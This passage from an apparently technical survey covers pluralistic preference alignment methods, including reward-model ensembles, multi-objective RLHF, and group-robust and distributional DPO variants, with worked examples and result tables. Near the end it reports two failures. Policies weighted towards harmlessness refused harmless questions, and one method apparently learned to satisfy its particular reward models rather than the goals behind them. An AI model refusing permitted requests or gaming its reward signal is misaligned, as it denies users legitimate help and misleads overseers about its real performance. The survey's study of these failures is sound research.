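2. Train a reward model so that σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is as close as possible to p in squared error.
3. Compute the remaining error e = p − q for each pair, using the votes of the ensemble so far.
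4. Train a new reward model from the same starting model, this time minimising the average of (e − σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))².
5. Add it to the ensemble, choose all the weights again to minimise the squared error, and return to step 3.

The procedure stops when the ensemble reaches a chosen size or the error on validation data stops falling. The logistic function σ replaces the all-or-nothing vote during training because the vote has no useful gradient.

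For example, suppose people prefer tact to bluntness by 80–20 on the question about the novel and by 60–40 on a question about how to decline an invitation. The first reward model votes for tact on both, which leaves errors of −0.2 and −0.4. The loss in step 4 depends on which response the data lists first, but its average over both orders is lowest when σ equals 0.5 + e, which is 0.3 for the novel and 0.1 for the invitation. The second model therefore votes for bluntness on both. If the two models have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, tact gets 70% of the vote on each question, which is too low for the novel and too high for the invitation. A third model therefore learns to vote for tact on the novel and bluntness on the invitation.

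| Ensemble | Weights | Vote for tact, novel | Vote for tact, invitation | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactful on both | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.10 |
| Add: blunt on both | 0.7, 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 0.01 |
| Add: tactful about the novel, blunt about the invitation | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0 |

In a seeded ensemble, every member has the same training target. Here, each new member's target is whatever the earlier members got wrong, so training pushes it towards views that the ensemble lacks.

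### Results on four datasets

Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight reward models, based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets in which several judges had compared the same responses. The judges were people, except in PersonalLLM, where they were ten existing reward models. The last column gives the average rank correlation between pairs of ensemble members, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

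| Dataset | Pairs | Judges per pair | Average majority | Correlation between members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% | 0.15 (−0.33 to 0.69) |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 | 76% | 0.26 (0.15 to 0.35) |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.20 (−0.06 to 0.43) |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.6 | 84% | 0.40 (0.22 to 0.50) |

The baseline was an ideal single reward function that votes with the majority on every held-out pair. No trained model could match it in practice, because doing so requires the test labels. Ensembles of two to four members still had a lower calibration error than this baseline on all four datasets. Adding members beyond about six brought little improvement.

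This ideal reward function is easier to beat than it seems, because it has to vote 100–0 on every pair. An ensemble made of any reward function and its exact opposite, with equal weights, votes 50–50 on every pair without using any information about people's preferences. Its squared error on a pair with a majority share of p is (p − 0.5)², compared with (1 − p)² for the ideal reward function. The ensemble's error is lower by 0.75 − p, so it does better overall whenever the average majority is below 75%. By this calculation, its error would be lower by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, and higher by about 0.01 on PersonalLLM and 0.09 on Reddit TL;DR. The Reddit result is therefore the best evidence that the ensembles had learned where people disagree and by how much.

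Halpern and colleagues do not report two comparisons that would have been informative. The first is with a single reward model, which can predict shares through the Bradley–Terry formula and might have matched the ensemble's accuracy. The second is with an ensemble of eight reward models that differ only in seed, which would have shown how much fitting to the remaining errors adds.

Diversity was measured by having every reward model rank the same 100 responses to each of 50 prompts that the ensembles had not seen. The responses were sampled from the model before preference training. The correlation between rankings is Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 on average for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The average of 0.40 on Reddit TL;DR means that two members ordered about 70% of pairs of responses the same way. On MultiPref the figure was about 58%, and one member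 had a negative correlation with six of the other seven.

The members clearly differed, but low correlation is weak evidence that they had learned different human preferences. Poorly trained reward models would also disagree, and so do reward models that differ only by seed. Halpern and colleagues print the members' top-ranked responses to prompts picked as illustrations, and these suggest differences in style more than in values. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the first five members all ranked cautious, neutral answers highest, though these varied in tone, emphasis and length. When it asked for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth members ranked the same answer highest. One model wrote all the candidate responses, and it may never have produced the sharply opposed answers that would have separated the members.

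### What pairwise shares leave open

Matching every pairwise share does not reveal which opinions the same person holds. In the example with the novel and the invitation, suppose 40% of people want tact on both questions, 40% want tact about the novel and bluntness about the invitation, and 20% want the reverse. The shares are again 80–20 and 60–40, so the three-member ensemble in the table is still perfectly calibrated. But one of its members is blunt on both questions, which nobody wants, and no member suits the last 20% on both. Because many different populations produce the same shares, as with the hidden types in EM-DPO, Halpern and colleagues look for any ensemble that fits and do not try to reconstruct the real groups.

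Pairwise shares don't determine people's favourite answers either. If we add answer C, which advises asking the friend what kind of feedback she wants, and all six possible rankings of A, B and C are equally common, then every pair splits 50–50 and each answer is the favourite of a third of the population. Two reward functions, one ranking the answers A, C, B and the other B, C, A, match all three splits exactly, but neither puts C first.

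In *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine what k equally weighted rankings can preserve from a larger set of n rankings. Under their rule for protecting favourites, if enough people place the same set of answers at the top, a proportional number of the k rankings must do so too. With k = 3, this rule would require one ranking to put C first. They proved that the rule can always be satisfied, and quickly, but it needs people's full rankings, which ordinary preference pairs do not supply. Preserving the proportions on every pair is harder. For any k of at least 2 and n of at least k + 2, there are sets of n rankings for which no k rankings can do this, even with the proportions rounded down to whole rankings. This does not contradict the theorem about small ensembles, which limits only the average error over pairs. Pairwise proportions can always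 be preserved if the answers lie on a line, for instance from gentlest to bluntest, and people like an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

### From reward functions to policies

Halpern and colleagues ranked 100 responses instead of training policies on their reward functions, so their results are not direct evidence of what an ensemble of trained language models would write.

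They do work out how such policies should behave in theory, using the same formula for the optimal policy as DPO. Suppose seven of ten reward functions prefer A by one point, three prefer B by one point, and the reference model gives both equal probability. At β = 0.1, the policy for each reward function almost always gives its preferred answer, so picking one of the ten policies at random gives A 70% of the time. At β = 1, each policy gives its preferred answer less often, and the figure falls to 59%. The mixture matches the votes at low β because of the same sharpening that removes the minority's answer from a single DPO model.

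It does so only if the reference model does not already favour one answer too heavily. Sharpening also makes it matter more that some people's favourite answers are missing. In the example with three answers, both policies would hardly ever give C, although a third of people like it best. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that a reward model can combine people's preferences well and still produce a policy that does not.

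Choosing a policy at random still doesn't account for who is asking. Halpern and colleagues suggest serving individual users by sending each one to the policy whose persona or description best matches a preference the user has stated. Their training method doesn't produce such descriptions, so after training, someone would have to work out which preferences each policy reflects.

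## Multi-objective RLHF: models that differ by the weights on their goals

In multi-objective RLHF, developers choose named goals, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and fit a separate reward model to each. They then train policies with different weights on these goals. This makes it clear from the start what sets each policy apart, and a user can choose a policy by its weights.

### One training run per weight vector

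Suppose there are m goals, with rewards r₁ to rₘ. A weight vector w = (w₁, …, wₘ) gives each goal a weight of zero or more, and the weights add up to 1. For each vector, developers train a policy to maximise

average of Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

This is the usual RLHF objective with a weighted sum as the reward, so the best policy also has the usual form:

π(y) ∝ ρ(y) exp(Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ(y) / β)

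Suppose the goals for the question about the dull novel are kindness and frankness. The tactful answer A scores 1 for kindness and 0 for frankness, and the blunt answer B scores the reverse. With β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, a policy with a weight of 0.6 on kindness gives A 88% of the time. At a weight of 0.5 it gives A half the time, and at 0.4 it gives A 12% of the time.

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers need a fine grid of weight vectors because small changes in the weights can change the policy a lot. A grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 vectors for two goals, 66 for three and 1,001 for five, and each vector needs its own training run.

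### The Pareto front and coverage sets

One policy dominates another if it scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. For example, if three policies score (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9) on kindness and frankness, none of them dominates another. A fourth policy that scored (0.4, 0.4) would not be on the front, because the second policy scores higher on both goals.

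*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines a coverage set as one that contains a best policy for every user of a given kind. If we know only that higher scores never make users less satisfied, the set needs one policy for each combination of scores on the Pareto front and is called a Pareto coverage set. If every user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of the scores, a smaller set, called a convex coverage set, is enough.

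Coverage in this sense concerns trade-offs between the chosen goals. It includes every user only if those goals capture everything that users care about.

### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues reduced the number of training runs to one per goal. They fine-tune one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the models' weights (their parameters, not the weights on the goals). If θᵢ stands for the parameters of the model trained on goal i, a user's model has the parameters

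θ = Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ

where the λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. Developers can set λ equal to the user's weights on the goals, or try several values and keep the best. Neither requires further training.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks often produces a useless network. The method relies on the averaged model scoring at least as high on every goal as the same average of the separate models' scores. Rame and colleagues tested this condition but could not prove it in general. They expect it to hold when the models share a pretrained starting point and stay close to it. That closeness makes averaging work here, although it limits the diversity of models that differ only by seed.

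In their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with pairs of reward models. For summaries, one reward model judged completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models with separate runs by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The averaged models needed only two training runs and came close to the results of many separate runs, with areas of 0.367 against 0.340 on news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts.

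### MODPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) adapted DPO to several goals in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*. Their method, multi-objective DPO (MODPO), still trains one policy per weight vector, but without reinforcement learning.

Take two goals, with preference pairs labelled for the first and a reward model r₂ already trained for the second. Let d₁ and d₂ be the reward gaps between the chosen and the rejected response on the two goals, and let Δ be the difference between their log-ratios of policy to reference model. The best policy for the weighted reward satisfies

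βΔ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂

The labels depend only on d₁, so MODPO solves for it and puts the result into the usual loss:

−log σ((βΔ − w₂d₂) / w₁)

This is ordinary DPO when all the weight is on the first goal. Otherwise, the second reward shifts the margin that the policy must reach.

Suppose the labels on the question about the novel favour A by 80–20, while a separate reward for frankness scores B one point higher. At β = 0.1, ordinary DPO makes A about a million times as probable as B. MODPO gives A 87% of the time with equal weights, and 39% of the time with a weight of 0.4 on the labelled goal. Sharpening still occurs, but the second goal can offset the majority's preference.

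Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for the helpfulness and harmlessness of the same answers. With simulated feedback, MODPO balanced the two goals at least as well as reinforcement learning did. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. MODPO also did better than training one DPO model per goal and averaging their parameters, as in rewarded soups.

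However, *ParetoHqD* (2025) reports that MODPO had difficulty covering the Pareto front because the goal with the preference labels dominated the training signal.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

A single policy can cover many trade-offs if developers put the weights in its prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each goal. During training, the reward for each response uses the weights in its prompt. Users can later ask for any other mix without retraining the model.

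Developers must then choose which weights to include in training. Lee and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over weight vectors with one parameter per goal. For two goals, the parameters (1, 1) make all weights equally likely, (5, 5) favours even weights and (0.5, 0.5) favours weights that put most of the emphasis on one goal. When they compared these three settings on HH-RLHF, (5, 5) worked best when the goals were harmlessness and helpfulness, and worst when they were humour and helpfulness.

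Good average performance can also hide poor results for some weights. If a change to the policy raises the weighted reward by one point for 90% of the weight vectors and lowers it by one point for the rest, the average rises by 0.8 points. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts from the current distribution and score the policy's responses.
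2. Adjust the distribution so that weights with low scores become more likely.
3. Draw weights for 64 prompts from the new distribution and train the policy on its responses with PPO.

Training therefore aims to maximise the policy's average weighted reward under the least favourable Dirichlet distribution. Step 2 scores each response roughly by its rank within its batch, so that a goal with numerically larger rewards doesn't dominate.

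Some trade-offs are harder to satisfy than others, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the policy could do better with those weights. The min-max regret rule in EM-DPO accounts for this by comparing each type's reward with what that type's own model achieves, but MAESTRO makes no such comparison.

Lee and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B as the starting model for every method. The table gives results for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that the front matches or beats, measured from a poor reference point, so higher is better. The last column is the weighted reward at the weight vector, out of 11, where the method did worst. Both metrics are averages over five seeds.

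| Method | How it produces different trade-offs | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | One PPO run per weight vector | 101.9 | – | – |
| Rewarded soups | Averages one model per goal | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | Averages models trained on mixtures of the goals | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model with target rewards in the prompt | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
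| Panacea | One model with the weights built into its LoRA layers | 20.4 | 7.72 | 0.32 |
| MAESTRO | One model with the weights in the prompt | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

Lee and colleagues give no hypervolume for the separate PPO runs, but their plots show MAESTRO matching or exceeding those runs with less than a tenth of the compute. It also led on both measures when the goals were humour and helpfulness. With only the prompt changed, a policy trained on one pair of goals covered four to five times the range of the untrained base model on the other pair, so it had learned something general about following stated weights.

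MAESTRO's advantage almost disappeared on Reddit summaries. Its hypervolume was 1.478, against 1.470 for Bone Soups, and two other methods had a higher average weighted reward. The two goals, good summaries and faithfulness to the post, barely conflict. Their reward models ranked pairs of responses the same way 44% of the time, close to chance. On BeaverTails, the reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed 26% of the time, so improving one usually made the other worse.

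Lee and colleagues also tried MO-ODPO, which trains a single policy with the DPO loss. It samples two responses, labels the one with the higher weighted reward as chosen and trains on the pair. In their tests, the policy gave nearly the same trade-off whatever weights the prompt contained. If the starting model's responses hardly differ along the two goals, changing the weights rarely changes which response is labelled as chosen, so the pairs provide little training signal about the weights. The original MO-ODPO paper reported a wide range of trade-offs, using a larger model, full fine-tuning and longer training. Lee and colleagues therefore attribute their narrow range to their own experimental setup.

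### Balance on average and balance every time

Weighted sums can miss some trade-offs on a front. Take the three policies from before, with scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.9), and suppose each policy gets the same scores with every answer. If the weight on kindness is w, the weighted scores are 0.2 + 0.7w, 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.7w. The balanced policy beats the kind one only if w is below 0.43, and the frank one only if w is above 0.57, so no weighting selects it, although neither of the other policies dominates it. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give this limit of linear methods as a reason for *EvoPref*, which instead evolves a population of LoRA adapters on three named goals.

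Choosing between policies at random can fill the gap. A system that picks one of the two extreme policies by coin toss averages (0.55, 0.55), which is better than the balanced policy on both goals. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the general result that mixing the policies of a convex coverage set is enough to build a Pareto coverage set. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds that weighted sums can find every Pareto-optimal policy if policies may act at random, but not if they must be deterministic.

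But each user receives a single answer, not the average. If a user judges each answer by its weaker score, the balanced policy scores 0.5 every time. Each extreme policy scores 0.2, so the coin toss also scores 0.2, even though both of its average scores are 0.55. Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with commuters. A commuter with a flexible employer can arrive late on some days if they are usually on time, but a good average doesn't help a commuter who is fined for every late arrival. Someone who asks once what to tell a friend about her novel is more like the second commuter.

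The same thing can happen within a single policy. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a kind, a balanced or a frank answer, with the same three pairs of scores. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the best policy gives the balanced answer 23% of the time and the kind and frank answers 38% each. At β = 0.01, the balanced answer falls to 0.3%. A user who asks for 50% kindness and 50% frankness would then nearly always get an answer that is mostly kind or mostly frank.

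Other ways of combining goals can favour balance. Qiu and colleagues recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises a policy's largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each goal. In the example, the best score is 0.9 on each goal. With equal weights, the balanced policy does better than the extremes under this rule, because its largest shortfall is 0.4 and theirs is 0.7. But the coin toss does better still, with an average shortfall of 0.35. To produce balance every time, the rule would have to apply to each answer rather than to the average.

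Training with such rules may be difficult. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried several nonlinear combinations with PPO, and they consistently made performance worse. Developers can at least measure the problem, as *MATO* (2026) does by giving models prompts with four stated preferences each and counting how many responses satisfy all four at an acceptable level. Choosing at random between lopsided answers would score badly on this measure.

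### Chosen weights compared with random seeds

A new weight vector changes the target of training, unlike a new seed. In the MODPO example, moving the weight by 0.1 changes the log-odds of A over B by 2.4. A seed effect with a standard deviation of 1, as assumed earlier for illustration, would usually be much smaller and could go in either direction. Users can also tell what to expect from a policy by looking at its weight vector, which they can't do with a seed.

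Changing the weights can even restore an answer that people reject by 80–20, which changing the seed almost never does in a well-fitted DPO model. This worked for the blunt answer only because frankness was a goal with its own reward. Suppose the goals are helpfulness and harmlessness instead, and people prefer the tactful answer on each by 80–20. Both reward gaps are then 1.39, and so is every weighted average of them. At β = 0.1, every policy on the front makes the tactful answer about a million times as probable as the blunt one. More generally, if every reward favours the same answer, no choice of weights can make the other answer rank higher.

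People may also agree on the weights but disagree about what a goal means. Two users could both want an assistant that puts harmlessness first, but one considers a joke about religion harmful and the other doesn't. A single harmlessness reward fitted to everyone's labels would mostly follow the majority on such jokes, whatever its weight. Developers could split harmlessness into narrower goals, but they would have to anticipate the disagreement and collect labels for each narrower goal. They could also fit a separate reward to each group of people rather than to each goal.

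A seeded ensemble needs no list of goals, so its models could in principle differ in ways that nobody thought to name. However, no labels would steer those differences towards views that people hold.

### Does a wider front serve more people?

Most of these studies measure how far the policies spread over the front, not how many people they suit. With a reference point of (0, 0), the three example policies have a hypervolume of 0.41. Removing the balanced policy lowers it to 0.32, and removing one of the extremes lowers it to 0.33. The two losses are almost the same even if nine users in ten want the balanced policy. Rame and colleagues also calculated an average reward over users, but assumed every weighting of two goals was equally common.

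The scores usually come from reward models or other automatic judges. Zhou and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation. *One Model for All* (2026), which also trains a single controllable model, acknowledges that human evaluation would be stronger evidence but uses rankings from reward models.

Lee and colleagues checked for this problem by rescoring the same responses with reward models not used in training. MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the front for Rewards-in-Context collapsed, which suggests that it had learned to satisfy particular reward models rather than the goals they represent.

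The check also showed that, for every method on HH-RLHF, policies with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward model scored these refusals highly, but the new one penalised them. Part of the apparent front therefore consisted of behaviour that few users would want, even those who care a lot about safety.

*UC-MOA* (2025) compared its method with Rewards-in-Context in a small human study. Twelve volunteers each saw two responses to each of five prompts about humour and helpfulness, without knowing which system had written them, and chose the one that better satisfied both goals. They preferred UC-MOA's response in 46 of 60 comparisons. This is evidence that its responses were better, but it doesn't measure coverage, because all the volunteers judged the same pairs by the same standard. To measure coverage,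 researchers would have to let people with different priorities choose among several weightings, then count how many preferred the response from their chosen weighting to that of a single default model.

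## Group-based preference methods

Group-based methods divide preferences by the people who hold them, rather than by goal as multi-objective RLHF does, so that a minority is represented separately in the training objective even if it supplied little data. Several methods from 2024 do this, and their names are easy to confuse. Group robust preference optimisation (GRPO) trains one policy for the group it fits worst. MaxMin-RLHF has a similar aim but finds the groups itself. Group distributional preference optimisation (GDPO) teaches a model how opinions are distributed within one group. The better-known GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares groups of sampled answers, not groups of people.

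### Group robust DPO

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, start from preference pairs labelled with the group of the person who chose, such as a country. They add the group's name to the prompt and look for the policy π that solves

min over π of max over groups g of L_g(π)

where L_g is the average DPO loss on group g's pairs. In ordinary DPO, a group that supplies 5% of the pairs has 5% of the influence. Here, only the group with the highest loss counts.

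Training uses an equivalent form, in which each group has a weight α_g and the weights add up to 1:

min over π of max over α of Σ α_g L_g(π)

The algorithm alternates between multiplying each group's weight by exp(η L_g), where η is a step size and L_g is the group's loss, and taking a DPO step using the new weights, rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose two groups have equal weights and losses of 0.4 and 0.9, and η = 1. The weights become proportional to 0.5 × e^0.4 = 0.75 and 0.5 × e^0.9 = 1.23, which gives 0.38 and 0.62 after rescaling. If the losses stayed the same, ten updates would bring the weights to 0.01 and 0.99. In practice, the algorithm draws one pair at a time and updates only that pair's group, with a correction that stops small groups from being underweighted.

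How much the weights matter depends on whether the prompts name the group. Suppose one group always wants the tactful answer A about the dull novel and the other always wants the blunt answer B. Without group names, any reward gap that lowers one group's loss raises the other's, so the larger loss is smallest when the gap is zero. The policy then keeps the reference model's odds of A against B, whether the population splits 50–50 or 99–1. With group names, the model can learn A for one group's prompts and B for the other's, so both losses can fall.

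Ramesh and colleagues show that, when prompts identify the group, the best policy for the worst-off group's KL-penalised reward is the same as the ordinary RLHF optimum. A flexible enough model would therefore learn it from ordinary DPO too, so the weights can help only when groups compete for limited model capacity or training time. This fits their observation that the method offers no significant advantage when the groups have similar amounts of data and are similarly hard to learn.

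"Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF" tested its method on Gemma-2B with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. It used the identity preference optimisation (IPO) loss instead of the DPO loss. IPO pulls the difference in log-ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2β). On 80–20 labels with β = 0.1 and equal reference probabilities, IPO makes the majority's answer about 20 times as probable as the minority's, while DPO makes it about a million times as probable. Averaged over five seeds, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and higher accuracy than ordinary IPO for the worst-served country, and it narrowed the gap between countries.

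However, the chosen response in every pair was the most common answer in that country. If 55% of Japanese respondents held one view and 45% another, the second view was never the chosen response. The method protected each country's most common view but discarded disagreement within the country. Keeping that disagreement would create a different problem. A group that splits 60–40 has a loss of at least 0.67 however well the model fits it, so the algorithm would keep adding weight to the group as if the model fit it poorly.

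### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, do not need group labels. They sort annotators into hidden types from their choices, much as EM-DPO does, but assign each annotator entirely to the best-fitting type. They then fit one reward model per type and train a single policy to maximise

min over types u of (average of r_u) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the type with the lowest average reward and takes a PPO step using that type's reward model. *MPO* (2025) relates this to multi-objective RLHF, since maximising the lowest reward is the same as maximising a weighted sum of rewards under the least favourable weights. The algorithm compares raw rewards across types, so Shirali and colleagues' objection about added constants applies to it.

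Chakraborty and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much a group loses when a policy follows one pooled reward instead of the group's own. For rewards that are linear in the features of a response, the bound rises as the group's share of the population shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive.

In a small experiment with MaxMin-RLHF, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for a population in which 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced long, positive reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because the majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so short, positive reviews could satisfy both groups.

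The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of groups with different preferences, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preferences, favoured the trained model's answer over the starting model's. Each cell gives one figure for each group in the pair.

| Training | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
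| One reward model, groups mixed 1:1 | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
| One reward model, groups mixed 10:1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

When the first group supplied ten times as many annotators, training left the second group worse off than no training. MaxMin-RLHF avoided this, but its reward models apparently came from an even mix of annotators, so the 1:1 row is the fairer comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained eight, two and three points under MaxMin-RLHF. Balancing the data accounts for nearly two-thirds of the second group's improvement over the 10:1 models. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about seven points.

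### GDPO

A single policy can also keep conflicting answers apart. Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *No Preference Left Behind*, train a model to state a belief before it answers. A belief is a degree of agreement with some position, such as "very bad job" for a question about how the European Union has responded to climate change. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then

p(y | x) = Σ p(b | x) × p(y | x, b)

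where the sum runs over all beliefs b. The GDPO loss has two parts, one for each factor:

- The calibration loss, KL(p(b | x), p\*(b | x)) − log p(b | x), is lowest when the model states each belief as often as the group holds it. Here p\* is the group's distribution of beliefs, and the second term is averaged over the beliefs in the data.
- The preference loss is the usual DPO loss, but with the belief added to the prompt for both the policy and the reference model.

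Splitting the loss prevents β from changing how often the model follows each group's preference. If 80% of people want tact and 20% want bluntness, the calibration loss trains the model to begin with "tactful" 80% of the time. DPO then sharpens only the distribution over what follows. The labels no longer conflict, because the tactful answer is always preferred after "tactful" and the blunt answer is always preferred after "blunt". Ideally, the model gives the blunt answer 20% of the time even at β = 0.1, where ordinary DPO would almost never give it.

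Yao and colleagues tested this on survey questions that GPT-3.5 had turned into short dialogues, using separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. The table gives results for Pythia-2.8B. The distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's beliefs and the country's, which is 0 when the two are identical. The match is the share of answers in which GPT-4o found the belief the model had just stated.

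| Country | Distance: SFT | Distance: DPO | Distance: GDPO | Match: SFT | Match: DPO | Match: GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 | 47% | 47% | 58% |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 | 44% | 39% | 57% |
| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 | 44% | 47% | 59% |

DPO moved the models away from the population, as its formula predicts, and GDPO brought them closer than supervised fine-tuning had. The ordering was the same for GPT-2 Large. The calibration loss alone greatly reduced the distance, but the preference loss alone did not. When models wrote Amazon film reviews, with the star rating treated as the belief, GDPO also came closest to the real spread of ratings.

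However, in about four out of ten answers, GPT-4o did not find the belief that GDPO had stated. A model can therefore state beliefs in nearly the right proportions but express them in different proportions in its answers. Yao and colleagues list two other limits: each group needs its own model, and the data must state people's beliefs. When it doesn't, they suggest inferring the beliefs with stance-detection software.

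### A-IPO's criticism of GDPO

Wang, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *A-IPO*, object that GDPO depends on an accurate division into beliefs, and that it leaves those beliefs out of the reward. Their alternative, adaptive intent-driven preference optimisation, infers an intent from the prompt and rewards responses that fit it. With Δ for the usual difference in log-ratios between the chosen and rejected responses, and s for how much better the chosen response fits the intent, the log-odds of the choice become

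βΔ + λs

where λ sets the strength of the new term. Whenever the chosen response fits the intent better, they argue, this increases the preference margin by λs.

GDPO's implicit reward for a response is β log(π(y | x, b)/ρ(y | x, b)), which can differ for each belief b. For example, a blunt answer can have a high reward after the belief "blunt" and a low one after "tactful".

The extra intent term does not necessarily make the policy's preference stronger. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people's choices determine only the sum of this term and the policy's own term, which is β times the difference between its log-ratios. If fitting the labels requires a sum of 1.39 and the intent term supplies 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the log-ratios have to differ by only 8.9, not 13.9. Adding the intent term increases the margin by λs if the policy stays fixed, but training with it reduces the difference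 the policy has to learn. In the training loss as printed, however, the term is outside the logistic function. There it compares two fixed responses with the intent and does not depend on the policy, so it could affect only the inferred intents.

The objection to dividing people by belief is fair, but it also applies to A-IPO. Its intent module is a classifier trained on labelled intents. The main benchmark, REAL-PREF, consists of culturally specific questions and has 231 intent categories. The module receives only the prompt and background facts retrieved for that prompt, so two people who ask the same question in the same words get the same inferred intent, even if one wants tact and the other bluntness.

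A-IPO had a higher win rate than GDPO in all six comparisons. On REAL-PREF, it scored 68.1% against GDPO's 61.8% with GPT-2 Large, and 41.6% against 38.9% with Pythia-2.8B. Removing the intent term lowered A-IPO's scores to 62.1% and 40.2%, so the term seems to have helped, at least with GPT-2 Large.

However, these benchmarks do not test what GDPO was designed to do. In GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, which covers opinions in the United States, the preferred response always expresses the most popular answer. On a question where 56% of people choose that answer, a model that matched the population perfectly would express another view 44% of the time and score lower for it.

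### Groups of answers: GRPO

The GRPO used in reinforcement learning comes from DeepSeekMath, a model for mathematics, according to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then calculates the answer's advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

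Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. It also limits the size of each update and penalises distance from the reference model. PPO normally needs a critic, a second network that estimates the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need this extra network, which is typically as large as the policy (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

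In mathematics, a program can check the answers. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the usual scheme, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for any other. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from comparing them.

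In GRPO, people's preferences enter only through the reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes information about how widely people share them. Suppose a reward model trained on 80–20 labels gives tactful answers a reward of 1.39 and blunt answers zero, and the policy writes six tactful answers and two blunt ones. The advantages are 0.58 for each tactful answer and −1.73 for each blunt one. With 51–49 labels, the reward gap would be only 0.04, but the advantages would be the same, so a bare majority would push the policy as hard as a large one. Even so, GRPO amplified majorities less than DPO did in Liu and colleagues' survey experiment.

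### Ratings from different groups of people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The 1,761 responses had an average of about three raters each, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

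Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. These percentages come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in the odds of a higher rating, not in points on the scale.

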